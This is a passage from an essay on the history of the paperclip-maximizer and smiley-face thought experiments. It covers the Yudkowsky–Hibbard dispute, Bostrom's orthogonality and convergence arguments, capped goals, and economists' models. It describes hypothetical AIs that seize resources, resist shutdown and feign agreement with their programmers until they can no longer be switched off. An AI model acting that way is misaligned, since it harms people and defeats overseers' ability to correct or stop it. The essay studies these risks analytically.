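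The plan came up again in May 2003. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, had accused Yudkowsky's institute of ignoring politics, and Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific regulation that would help. Hibbard replied that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation. One proposal then under discussion was that experts on human behaviour should train machines to value happiness as it appears in faces, voices and body language.

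On 29 May Yudkowsky answered that "euphoride", evidently a drug that makes people euphoric, would satisfy this formula, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to work as long as it lacked the physical power to replace humans with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose a fight against humans.

He wrote this eleven weeks after his first known mention of paperclips and only nineteen days after the message to Hibbard. In that message he had not described training as a source of bad goals, but in the mannequin case the bad outcome does come from training.

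Hibbard replied the next day that Yudkowsky was describing a tight loop of stimulus and response, and that such a loop has nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that a truly intelligent machine builds a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term effects of its actions. Such a machine would come to associate happiness with family life, food, freedom and worthwhile work, much as a baby's simple responses to warmth and milk grow into a rich attachment to its mother. Hibbard used himself as an example, saying that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but that it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. He also complained that Yudkowsky's argument would defeat any definition of a machine's values by what it can observe.

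*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* replaced the mannequins with smiley faces a year later. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI trained to make humans smile "may acquire a utility function" that tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces would satisfy. By December 2005, Wikipedia's article on friendly AI included the mannequin example. On the article's discussion page, *Talk:Friendly artificial intelligence*, a newcomer asked how an intelligence able to tile the solar system could fail to tell living humans from mannequins it had made.

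### From smiles to smiley faces

Yudkowsky answered that question most fully in 2008 in *Magical Categories*, which begins with a story that circulates among computer scientists. The US Army wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It classified all of these correctly, along with another 100 that the researchers had held back. The Pentagon then ran its own tests and found that the network did no better than chance. The researchers had taken the tank photographs on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of detecting tanks.

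The story may well be false. In a footnote to a book chapter published the same year, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not find a first-hand report of it, but he maintained that such failures are a real concern for people who build neural networks.

Unintended concepts are hard to rule out because there are so many of them. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept here is a rule that sorts every possible image into "yes" or "no", and there are 2^(2^65,536) such rules. Each labelled photograph settles the answer for one image and so eliminates exactly half of the remaining concepts. After a hundred photographs, 2^(2^65,536 − 100) remain, which is still an enormous number. Which of these the program settles on depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some concepts over others, which need not match what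 the engineers have in mind.

Yudkowsky applied this to smiles by listing what a machine might see while it is being trained and what it might come across later. Two concepts that fit his examples look like this:

| Object | In the training set? | "A smile on a human face" | "A smile-shaped pattern" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of people smiling | Yes | Smile | Smile |
| Frowns, cats, boats, cars | Yes | Not a smile | Not a smile |
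| A new photograph of someone smiling | No | Smile | Smile |
| Galaxies, tiny factories | No | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| A smiley face built from molecules | No | Not a smile | Smile |

The two concepts agree on every training example, so the machine's score is the same whichever it learns. They disagree only about an object that nobody thought to show it. From there the disaster follows in a few steps:

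1. The machine learns a concept that fits all the examples, and its builders make that concept the thing it values.
2. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it pleases people and appears to work.
3. It becomes far more intelligent and learns to build things molecule by molecule.
4. It can now make objects that were never in its training set, and its concept counts some of them as smiles.
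5. These objects are much cheaper than happy people, so it makes as many of them as it can.

A molecular smiley face would take far less matter than a smiling person. If each face took a million atoms (an invented figure), a gram of carbon, with about 5 × 10^22 atoms, would be enough for 50 quadrillion faces, or roughly six million for every person alive. A machine that adds up smiles would then have no use for people, and their protests would barely change its total. In a message to Hibbard in June 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that by then "your frantic frowns are outweighed" by the vast number of tiny faces.

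Putting molecular faces in the training set and labelling them as wrong would solve the problem for molecular faces. Yudkowsky objected that people have not imagined most of the borderline cases a superintelligence could create, and that some of them raise moral questions nobody has yet faced. He gave the example of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose life support became the subject of a long legal fight. A machine that had learned to tell living people from dead ones from pictures of ancient Greece would have no basis for classifying her, because nobody there was on life support, so the question had never affected how anyone labelled a picture.

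### The quarrel of 2006

The smiley faces became the subject of a public dispute when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume Bostrom was editing. Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of how AI projects fail, and asked whether Hibbard's machine would end up tiling the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He explained that the editors had wanted him to quote specific people, and that he had picked Hibbard because Hibbard had put the idea in a peer-reviewed journal, though Hibbard had presented the piece as a column summarizing a draft of his book.

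On 5 June Hibbard sent three objections. He said he had never proposed neural networks like the Army's. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than any person could, and tiny pictures would not fool it. He also said he had revised the plan in 2004, replacing the hard-wired recognizer with two learning processes that run side by side. One would keep learning to recognize humans and their happiness, with the agreement of those humans as its reward, and the other would learn how to behave, with human happiness as its reward.

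Hibbard's public statement *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) put the objection more sharply. It argued that Yudkowsky's story needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Hibbard called these assumptions contradictory and attributed them to a "preference for drama over reason".

Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell the two images apart, since they are different strings of ones and zeros and any computer can detect the difference. The important question is whether the machine puts them in the same category, and the images alone don't determine that. He then reversed the tank story. Suppose the researchers had wanted to detect the weather and the network had learned to detect tanks instead. With the same photographs and labels, detecting tanks would now look like the stupid mistake. People call the machine stupid because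 they measure it against what they wanted. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made this mistake himself for some years.

The machine also would not notice the fault in its concept and report it. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote, and there is no sensible reader inside the machine to reject the code if it looks wrong. This is the strongest part of the argument, because it removes the contradiction that Hibbard had complained of. A machine can fully understand that humans don't count molecular faces as smiles, but this knowledge changes nothing if molecular faces are what it values.

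In his longest reply, on 15 June, Hibbard agreed that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize as accurately as any human". But he argued that people understand one another because they classify things in much the same way, and that nearly everyone agrees a molecular smiley face is not a human. A sufficiently intelligent machine, he said, would learn to share this consensus if it was rewarded for agreeing with humans. He also thought Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm. Hibbard meant any process in which rewards shape behaviour, including evolution and the scientific method, and he asked Yudkowsky to show either that no such process could produce intelligence or that every intelligent one must turn out unfriendly.

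The appeal to consensus doesn't solve the problem, because a machine rewarded for agreement also has to learn from examples what counts as agreement. Yudkowsky suggested that molecular loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!" might satisfy the revised design, just as tiny faces had satisfied the old one.

Hibbard had a stronger argument in continued learning, though he did not press it. If people keep correcting the machine after its training, then the first time it makes a molecular face, somebody can tell it that the face doesn't count. Yudkowsky's story leaves no time for this, because his machine is either too weak to make the faces or already too powerful for anyone to correct. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly and visibly the machine would go from one to the other, and neither man had any evidence about that in 2006.

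Yudkowsky also argued that Hibbard's proposal would fail even if the machine learned exactly which human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. He warned in *Magical Categories* that once the machine was powerful enough, it would tear off people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and start making copies. In this version the training works, and the mistake is choosing smiles to stand for happiness.

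Hibbard eventually conceded something close to this. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged that a machine built to his plan would maximize its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still considered the smiley faces an error on Yudkowsky's part and now called them "moot". But the flaw he accepted is much like the drug that Yudkowsky had mentioned in passing in May 2003, just before the mannequins.

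### A story about training

The smiling-faces story closely matches the reading of the paperclip story in which the fault lies in training. The builders want people to be happy and train a machine on sensible examples, but it fills the galaxy with worthless tiny faces that nobody asked for, even carelessly. Yudkowsky was telling this story about fifteen years before Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment".

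Their terms do not fit Hibbard's case exactly, because his plan has two stages. In the first, a recognizer learns the wrong concept from good examples, much like the agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors. In the second, the builders install the recognizer as another machine's values, and that machine pursues exactly what they gave it. For the second machine, the builders specified the wrong goal, which is a failure of outer alignment. The 2004 version, in which a single AI "may acquire" its utility function by training, is closer to what people now call inner misalignment.

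By 2006 Yudkowsky had his own terms. His chapter distinguished philosophical failure, in which people build the wrong thing, from technical failure, in which they misunderstand what their code will do. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later attack on the argument, quotes his definition of technical failure, in which the code faithfully does what the programmers wrote but not what they think they wrote. He classed Hibbard's machine as a technical failure. Bad instructions in code and bad training would both count as technical failures, so the category does not separate the two readings of the paperclip story either.

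Yudkowsky later claimed that he had always meant the paperclips as a lesson about goals that come out of training. He clearly had such a lesson in mind by the end of May 2003, but he taught it with mannequins and smiley faces. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* mentions both smiley faces and paperclips, but explains how the machine got its goal only for the smiley faces. At most, the record from these years supports the conclusion that he thought of paperclips and smiley faces as examples of the same kind of future.

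### The chapter of 2008

The chapter appeared in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, with a footnote pointing readers to Hibbard's objections. Yudkowsky intended it as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people who linked to *Creating Friendly AI* to link to the chapter instead. During the quarrel with Hibbard, he said he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in the older book that he still considered correct.

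The chapter is best known for Yudkowsky's sentence "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," which goes on to say that people are made of atoms the AI can use for something else. That could be paperclips, smiley faces or computers for proving a theorem, and the AI's goal could have come from an order, a bug or a training process. The LessWrong Wiki later put the sentence at the top of its entry on the paperclip maximizer, where it serves as a summary of the example.

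### Clippy, and the difficulty of real paperclips

LessWrong opened in 2009, and someone soon registered an account called Clippy and wrote comments in the character of a paperclip maximizer, a machine that cared only about paperclips. Clippy was also the popular name of the animated paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office. The site's wiki describes the character as a maximizer that has not "FOOMed", the site's slang for going through an intelligence explosion, and that is trying to talk to humans. The character had its own wiki page and a list of frequently asked questions. The joke depends on Clippy being too weak to overpower anyone, so it has to argue, bargain and be civil.

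In one early discussion, a sceptical member asked who would build a paperclip maximizer and how long it would last in the wild. He also asked which arrangements of matter counted if the paperclips were a metaphor, and whether a cockroach was a paperclip maximizer, since it behaves as though it wants to fill the universe with its DNA. Another member answered that the paperclips were a metaphor and that nobody expected a literal paperclip maximizer. This member said the example stood for any very powerful system with little or no moral worth by human standards, which would include a superintelligent, unconscious cockroach. The sceptic found this too vague because it didn't specify how close to human wishes a machine had to come before it stopped being a paperclip maximizer.

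The instruction reading also appeared on the site. In the same discussion, someone asked whether the story was supposed to be about a paperclip manufacturer with an ambitious IT department, and why the government wouldn't simply step in. Another commenter replied that many businesses already do terrible harm as a side effect, and that a wood chipper able to pick things up would be dangerous if it couldn't tell trees from people. The reply didn't dispute that a manufacturer was involved. So even among people who used the example constantly, some pictured a company that had wanted paperclips, and others were willing to defend that version.

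Members also argued over whether anyone could make a machine want real paperclips. One who worked at the Singularity Institute thought this might be harder than giving it human values, because paperclips depend on human evolution and a good deal of accidental culture, and an AI has no built-in vocabulary for their shape, their material or their ability to hold sheets of paper together. One opponent proposed specifying a steel wire 10 centimetres long and 1 millimetre thick, and the position of each bend. Another suggested collecting a million paperclips, finding the 10,000 most alike, and counting anything within their range of variation as a paperclip.

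Somebody then proposed doing the same with a million people, to show what was wrong with the method. Any such definition leaves out things that belong. Leaving out a few odd paperclip designs doesn't matter, but a definition of "person" that leaves out some people is a catastrophe. It takes human judgement to know which omissions matter, and to decide whether a staple or a one-pound figurine of a paperclip counts as a paperclip.

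The member from the Institute conceded that a machine that tiles the universe with some arbitrary thing is easier to build than a friendly one, but he had doubts about paperclips in particular. Those doubts are a problem for the literal story, especially for a version in which the paperclips come about by accident, because a process that misses its target is unlikely to produce something as specific as an office paperclip. The problem disappears if paperclips stand for whatever a failed process happens to produce.

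### Outside the circle

In his 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, Yudkowsky argued that a good future depends on many human values at once and that a machine with a simple goal would not produce one. This extended the argument against Hibbard from smiles to every proposal of the same type.

By then the example was spreading beyond the people who had made it up. In May 2012 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was asked whether an AI without empathy would turn into a psychopath. He answered on his blog with the paperclip maximizer, which he credited to Yudkowsky. He wrote that such a machine would destroy the Earth for its iron, but that calling it a psychopath makes no more sense than calling a nuclear weapon one, because human norms never applied to it.

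The mathematician Timothy Gowers objected in the comments that a machine this intelligent would ask itself why it cared so much about paperclips, and that only a serious lack of intelligence could keep it from asking. He doubted that such a machine could exist. Another commenter referred him to Yudkowsky's 2011 paper. Aaronson instead asked him to imagine that the machine felt the equivalent of an orgasm with every paperclip it made. Very intelligent people rarely reason their way out of wanting orgasms. Gowers replied that this motive was human enough to make the machine comparable to a person. Aaronson had brought up paperclips to show that the two were not comparable, but he told Gowers he was right.

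## Bostrom's fuller account and the objections to it, 2012 to 2018

In May 2012, the journal *Minds and Machines* published Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will*, which argued that a very intelligent machine could go on caring about paperclips. Gowers doubted this in the same month. Bostrom had written in 2003 that such a mind "seems perfectly possible", without saying much about why. The paper gave his reasons and explained why a machine with a pointless goal would be dangerous. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which set the paperclip machine in a factory, reached a far larger audience, partly through newspaper coverage.

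### Paperclips, sand and the digits of pi

Bostrom wrote in his 2012 paper that a machine's only basic goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, to calculate the digits of pi indefinitely, or to maximize the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it could ever affect. Any of these would serve his argument, which needs only a goal that nobody could mistake for wise.

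The argument for the orthogonality thesis rests on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as skill at planning. A search for the best plan works the same way whatever the plan is for, so a more powerful search doesn't favour one goal over another. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as a very stupid system that might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, or an intelligent system that might not stay intelligent for long because it urgently wanted to be stupid.

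One objection is that a machine that learned enough would discover that paperclips don't matter and stop wanting them. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and still have no motive to stop making paperclips. Bostrom welcomed this support but did not want to depend on it. He argued that even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them. High intelligence also might not bring those beliefs with it, or engineers might be able to build a mind so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

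He also borrowed a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his own pain normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could be an excellent planner either way.

Bostrom also wrote in the paper that an AI with a simple goal like these would be not just possible but easier to create than one with humanlike values. This is hard to dispute for the digits of pi, which a short program can define exactly, but it is less obvious for paperclips, as LessWrong's members had found when they tried to define one by the length of its wire and the position of its bends. When Bostrom repeated the claim in his conclusion, he mentioned only pi.

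The claim also describes someone writing the goal into the machine. Bostrom gave three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers were competent, one can ask what goal they wanted it to have. If engineers made it by copying a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. Otherwise, one can work out what it would need to achieve almost any goal. He did not list training as a source of goals, but the last method would still work for a trained machine because it doesn't require knowing the goal.

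### What almost any goal requires

This last method is instrumental convergence, and Bostrom credited the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro with two pioneering papers on it from 2008. Omohundro had argued that advanced AI systems would show "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom agreed with the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that most people file tax returns, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. They file because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with everything else they want.

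In the argument for orthogonality, paperclips show that a clever machine can have a pointless goal, and in the argument for convergence they show that a harmless-sounding goal can lead to enormous harm. The machine has a reason to survive because it must exist next year to make paperclips next year. Bostrom added that software can copy itself, so the machine need not preserve any particular computer as long as something with its goal carries on.

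It also has a reason to become more intelligent, but this reason has limits. An agent with good advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom gave the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. But an agent that could use unlimited resources and had a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value extra intelligence highly.

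Resources matter most to the story, because people and the things they live on are resources. People often stop acquiring things when more would bring them little benefit. Bostrom gave two reasons not to expect the same of a superintelligence. With good enough technology, it could turn almost any matter to almost any purpose, so it would always have a use for more. Acquiring more would also take very little effort, since the machine could launch a single probe that travels to other stars and builds copies of itself there. He estimated in the book that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build better defences for it.

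Bostrom limited this account to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He wrote that where several powerful agents compete, a latecomer might find that others had already taken everything, and that the competing agents would have strategic reasons for or against expansion that nobody fully understood. The economists who later wrote about paperclips concentrated on this condition.

### The factory

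The paperclip machine appears in *Superintelligence* in a chapter on what Bostrom called malignant failures, those that end in an existential catastrophe and so leave no chance to try again. In one type, perverse instantiation, a machine satisfies the literal terms of its goal in a way its programmers never intended, such as by paralysing people's faces into permanent smiles. In another, infrastructure profusion, it converts a large part of the universe into equipment for pursuing its goal.

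In Bostrom's new version, engineers design an AI to manage production in a factory and give it the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth, and then more and more of the observable universe, into paperclips. He noted that the case could be infrastructure profusion, if the harm comes from the factories, or perverse instantiation, if the harm comes from the paperclips beyond those the engineers wanted.

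In Bostrom's 2003 essay, a well-meaning team tried to give a superintelligence a good goal and made a big mistake. In the 2014 version, somebody wants a factory's product, and the engineers succeed in giving the machine exactly the goal they chose. Their mistake is choosing a goal with no limit. The factory version therefore fits the instruction reading almost perfectly, and its natural lesson is that the engineers should have asked more carefully.

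The rest of the chapter supports this, because Bostrom set aside the problem of getting a goal into a machine. When he discussed a machine whose goal is human happiness, he granted that defining happiness for a computer is difficult, but he asked readers to suppose that the programmers had managed it and left the difficulty for a later chapter. His examples are therefore cases in which the engineers install the goal correctly and it turns out badly. A case in which training installs some other goal would belong to the problem he postponed.

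Readers soon took the factory version for the original. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2017) credited the 2003 essay with the idea of an AI programmed to make as many paperclips as possible, although nobody in that essay wants paperclips. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a column for general readers, Gans (2018) described an engineer who switches on an AI for a simple task. A commenter on Yudkowsky's Arbital entry used the phrase differently, explaining that people who warn that an AI will become a paperclip maximizer mean that its goal will not be close enough to what humans want, not necessarily that the goal will be as easy to understand as making paperclips.

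### Asking for only a million

Bostrom argued that an AI might not stop making paperclips even if its goal had a limit, such as making at least a million. A sensible agent never becomes completely certain of a fact about the world, so after making a million the AI would still think there was some chance that it had miscounted or that some of its paperclips were defective.

The size of that chance hardly matters. Suppose the machine's utility is 1 if at least a million good paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is its probability of success. After finishing the job, it is 99.9999% sure that it has succeeded. Suppose also that it can check its stock again and replace anything faulty, and that each round of checking removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt.

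| Choice | Probability of success | Gain from the latest check |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 99.9999% | none |
| Check once | 99.99999% | 0.0000009 |
| Check twice | 99.999999% | 0.00000009 |
| Check three times | 99.9999999% | 0.000000009 |

The gain from the first check is less than one in a million but more than zero, and the machine gives up nothing it values to get it, so it checks. The same reasoning applies to every later check, and since bigger computers and better instruments would make the checks more reliable, the machine has a use for all the resources it can get.

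Asking for exactly a million paperclips would stop the machine from making extras, but it could still keep counting and inspecting the ones it had, and build vast computers to think about whether it had overlooked something. Bostrom had already made this point in a 2012 footnote about an agent that wants 32 paperclips. A target range, such as 999,000 to 1,001,000, doesn't help either, because the machine still can't be certain that its total falls inside the range.

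The table also shows that a tiny loss of utility per check would stop the checking, because all the possible future gains add up to less than one in a million. If each check lowered the machine's utility by 0.00000001, it would check twice and quit, because the third check would add less than that. The loss could come from a second goal that needs the same resources, or from a penalty for having large effects on the world, which Bostrom mentioned as an exception to his argument.

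Danger could also deter a machine with a capped goal. Suppose that seizing the world's computers carried a 1 in 100,000 risk that people would fight back and destroy the paperclips already made. That risk is more than ten times the most the machine could gain by checking, so it would do better to leave the computers alone. A machine without a cap would accept a 99% chance of making nothing in return for a 1% chance of a trillion paperclips. A cap therefore helps while people can still resist, but Bostrom's argument is about a machine already too powerful for resistance to matter. Gans adds that the machine might see a risk that people will use up its paperclips. It would then have to compare the risk of fighting them with the risk of leaving them alone.

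Bostrom also considered changing how the machine chooses rather than changing its goal. The economist Herbert Simon had observed that people rarely look for the best option, and instead *satisfice*, taking the first option that is good enough. An AI built this way might accept any plan with a 95% chance of producing a million paperclips. Running one factory would qualify, but so would converting the galaxy into paperclips, and Bostrom pointed out that nothing guarantees the machine will consider the factory first. He is right that there is no guarantee, but this doesn't show that the galaxy plan is likely. That depends on the order in which the machine considers its options, and engineers might be able to make it start with modest ones.

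Bostrom concluded that it is much easier to convince oneself that one has a solution than to find one, though he did not claim that the problem was insoluble. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group that worked through the book in 2014, lists further possibilities, including goals that take few resources to fulfil and machines that care only about the near future. A deadline would work similarly. If the order is for a million paperclips by midnight, nothing the machine does after midnight can change whether it met the order, so it has no reason to go on checking, though it could still do a great deal of damage before then.

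One member of the group wanted to drop paperclip maximizers. This member argued that people look after food, warmth, family and friends without combining them into one number, and that no sensible designer would build a mind that did. Another replied that human minds are messy because natural selection made them, and that somebody writing a mind from scratch could give it a single utility function. Neither had evidence about which kind of mind engineers would build.

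All these repairs apply to the instruction reading but hardly at all to the training reading, because a machine that acquired its goal during training has no order that an engineer could add a limit to.

### "It would know what we meant"

The most common objection to the factory story is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would understand that its owners wanted a reasonable number of paperclips. Hibbard had said something similar about smiling faces in 2006, and the objection is central to *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. Bostrom answered in his book that the machine may well understand what the programmers meant, but its final goal is the one they wrote into the code, and that goal does not include doing what they meant. It might even study their intentions so that it could pretend to share them until they could no longer switch it off.

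In short, the reply is that a machine can know something without caring about it, and this successfully answers the simple form of the objection. Yudkowsky had given Hibbard much the same answer.

One member of the reading group offered a better version. Suppose a machine is told to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone, disturbing the world or preventing life from going on as usual. Any disastrous result would break one of these conditions. The member argued that if the machine can't correctly understand "without killing", there is no reason to think it can correctly understand "make ten paperclips" either. The member acknowledged that engineers would not write a real AI's goals in English, but thought anyone able to specify the paperclips could specify the rest.

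This version doesn't rely on the machine's good will, because the conditions are part of the goal. Its weak point is assuming that every part of the order is equally easy to specify. LessWrong's members had already noticed, when comparing paperclips with people, that an error that is harmless in one definition can be fatal in another. Life going on as usual is also much harder to define than a paperclip, since even buying steel changes the world a little and the machine has to distinguish the changes that matter.

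The objection still has some merit, because Bostrom's reply shows only that understanding human intentions doesn't by itself make a machine safe. If a machine understands those intentions well, its builders might be able to make them its goal. Bostrom had suggested as much in 2003, when he wrote that a superintelligence could help work out the real intention behind a request, and he said in the book that the idea deserved more exploration.

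The objection applies only to the instruction reading, because it requires an instruction that the machine could misunderstand. On the training reading, the machine misunderstands nothing, so better understanding would not prevent the disaster.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a different objection, which *Superintelligence 12* quotes at length. He argued that people who fear AI project the psychology of dominant males onto intelligence itself. Human tyrants want power because natural selection shaped their ancestors to want it, and a machine has no such history. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote. This is a good objection to films about vengeful robots, but Bostrom could agree with all of it. The orthogonality thesis also separates goals from intelligence, and the paperclip machine takes over the world to make more paperclips, not out of a desire to dominate.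 To answer Bostrom, Pinker would have had to show that the machine did not need power to reach its goal, or that it would have other goals that held it back.

### Whether intelligence would bring better goals

Other critics deny that intelligence and goals can be separated. This is a more serious challenge, because if they are right, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is impossible, whether its goal came from an instruction or from training.

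In Gowers's version of the objection, an intelligent machine would ask itself why it cared so much about paperclips. It might, and it could probably find the answer in its code or training history. But it would change only if it saw that answer as a reason to change. People who decide to eat less sugar usually do so because they also care about their health, and the paperclip machine has no such second concern.

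Another version starts from the difficulty of writing down a complicated goal in advance. If engineers can't do it, an AI with such a goal will have to learn what the goal is. That learning looks a lot like reasoning about what to aim for, which a more intelligent machine should do better. On this view, greater intelligence should help builders who set out to make an ethical machine.

This may be true of some designs, but it gives no protection against a machine whose goal is simple enough to write down. It also depends on the machine learning the right concept. A cleverer learner will fit its examples better, but, as in the smiling faces example, more than one concept can fit the same examples perfectly. The machine will learn to be good only if its builders have somehow made goodness its learning target, which is the original problem.

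A third version appeared in the comments on a 2016 blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan. A reader suggested that a machine might have to simulate other minds to predict them, that some of these simulations might become conscious, and that after reflecting on morality they might take control of the whole system. The reader gave the orthogonality thesis a 50% chance of being true. The idea is ingenious, but there is no obvious reason why the simulated minds would win or why people would like their morality.

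Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence protects him from much of this criticism. If a critic insists that real intelligence includes good judgement about what is worth wanting, Bostrom can drop the word and describe the machine as extremely good at planning, and it would be no less dangerous. The definition makes the thesis easier to defend by narrowing it, but leaves open whether the methods engineers use to build good planners also tend to produce particular goals.

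### The economists

Caplan's own objection was to the claim about how fast AI would improve. Yudkowsky had challenged him to say which of four claims he denied: that intelligence can serve any goal, that a paperclip maximizer would harm people without hating them, that AI could become far more capable very quickly, and that all this made unfriendly AI a critical problem. Caplan accepted the claim about paperclips without argument. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but added that nothing else is either, including humanity. He rejected the claim about rapid gains in capability, and thought a dangerous AI plausible mainly because governments would build some on purpose. He found that prospect no more frightening than the unpleasant governments that already exist.

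A reader pointed out that if a machine with an innocent goal would still deceive people and seize resources, as Caplan had just agreed, then people could build a dangerous AI by accident, without a malevolent government. Caplan's position is consistent only if the accidental machines stay too weak to do much harm. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could predict when powerful AI would arrive, but that he expected the danger to follow soon after. He wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if an AI could pass for human in any one-hour test of ability and life was still going on as usual two years later.

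Gans took the machine's speed and power for granted and asked whether it would have an incentive to use them. He discussed his paper in a post on the blog Digitopoly, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017). There he explained that the story should worry economists because they know how hard it is to make one person act in another's interest, and because any engineer might switch on such a machine.

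Gans's model uses an idea from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who had described a "jungle" in which stronger agents take what they like from weaker ones. Gans ranks people by strength from 0 to 1. The paperclip AI begins at 0 and can spend resources on becoming stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people own a total of 100 units of resources in equal shares, so an AI of strength 0.5 can take 50 units. If going from 0 to 1 takes 50 units, and smaller increases take proportionally less, each increase in strength brings in twice the resources it uses. The AI therefore reaches strength 1 and takes everything, as in Bostrom's story, with 50 units left for paperclips.

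The result changes if each increase in strength uses more resources than the last. Suppose reaching a strength of *y* uses 100*y*² units. At 0.5 the AI takes 50 units, uses 25 and keeps 25. At full strength it would take 100 and use 100, leaving nothing for paperclips. So it stops at 0.5, and the stronger half of humanity keeps its property. Even in this simple model, the AI takes everything only if gaining strength uses few enough resources.

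Gans's main argument adds the assumptions that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in power. If the paperclip AI switched on such a specialist, the specialist would soon become stronger and take the paperclip AI's resources too, because resources help it gain more power. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips. A superintelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and leave the specialist switched off. It would still use AIs that specialize in research, because they have no power to take anything from it. Gans concluded that the paperclip AI would get its resources by trading and that people would be no worse off.

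The obvious way for the paperclip AI to get round this is to build a helper whose only goal is to fetch resources for it. Gans replied, adapting Bostrom's argument about the million paperclips, that the helper could never be sure its work was finished. It would therefore not switch itself off, and would keep building up power with resources that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips. If limited goals are as hard to write as Bostrom believed, the paperclip AI would also find it hard to write one for its helper.

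This argument is clever, but unlike a person, an AI can make exact copies of itself, as Bostrom had observed in 2012. Gans's definition of a control problem requires a conflict of interest, and the paperclip AI has none with its copy because both have the goal of making paperclips. Copies running on more computers might gain power more slowly than a specialist would, but they wouldn't turn against the original. Gans acknowledged that his result fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal, and that his paper could not settle whether this is possible. In the 2018 column, he thought the greater risk was a person who deliberately builds an AI to acquire power.

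Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, rely on prices and rivals instead. They imagine many AI agents and people sharing one environment, where a system chooses between their conflicting plans. Everyone reports how much each plan is worth to them, the system picks the plan with the highest total, and anyone whose presence changes the result pays for the harm to the others. Suppose another batch of paperclips is worth 10 to the paperclip AI, and stopping it is worth 1 to everyone else combined. The system allows the batch and charges the AI 1. Later, the next batch is worth only 2 to the AI, while the mounting damage has raised the value of stopping it to 5 for everyone else, so the system stops production.

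Ng and colleagues expect the AI to receive smaller and smaller rewards as paperclips pile up, but a true paperclip maximizer values the trillionth paperclip as much as the first. The rising harm to everyone else might still be enough for the system to reject more paperclips, since people would value their survival very highly. But if the AI values paperclips highly enough, its figure could exceed everyone else's combined, and the system would approve them.

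The researchers assume that the agents are roughly evenly matched, and they acknowledge that if one superintelligent agent dominates all the others, production will stop only when that agent wants it to. This is the situation Bostrom described. Neither objection depends on where the machine's goal came from, so a convincing version of either would make the story less alarming on both readings.

Rivals might also restrain the machine without protecting people. In 2016 another of Caplan's readers suggested that AIs would live in a society with a kind of Interpol to catch dangerous members, and that a paperclip maximizer would find it safer to cooperate. Someone replied by asking which human Interpol protects squirrels, cockroaches and bacteria. Ng and colleagues avoid this problem by including people among those whose valuations count. But they concede that nobody has a way to make powerful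 agents take part in such a system outside online markets designed for the purpose.

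## Press, games, jokes and corporations, 2014 to 2026

Bostrom's book came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States in September, and it brought the paperclip machine into the general press within weeks. In August Andrew Leonard published an article headlined "How paper clips could bring about the end of the world". On 11 September Chen (2014) retold the story at more length in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*.

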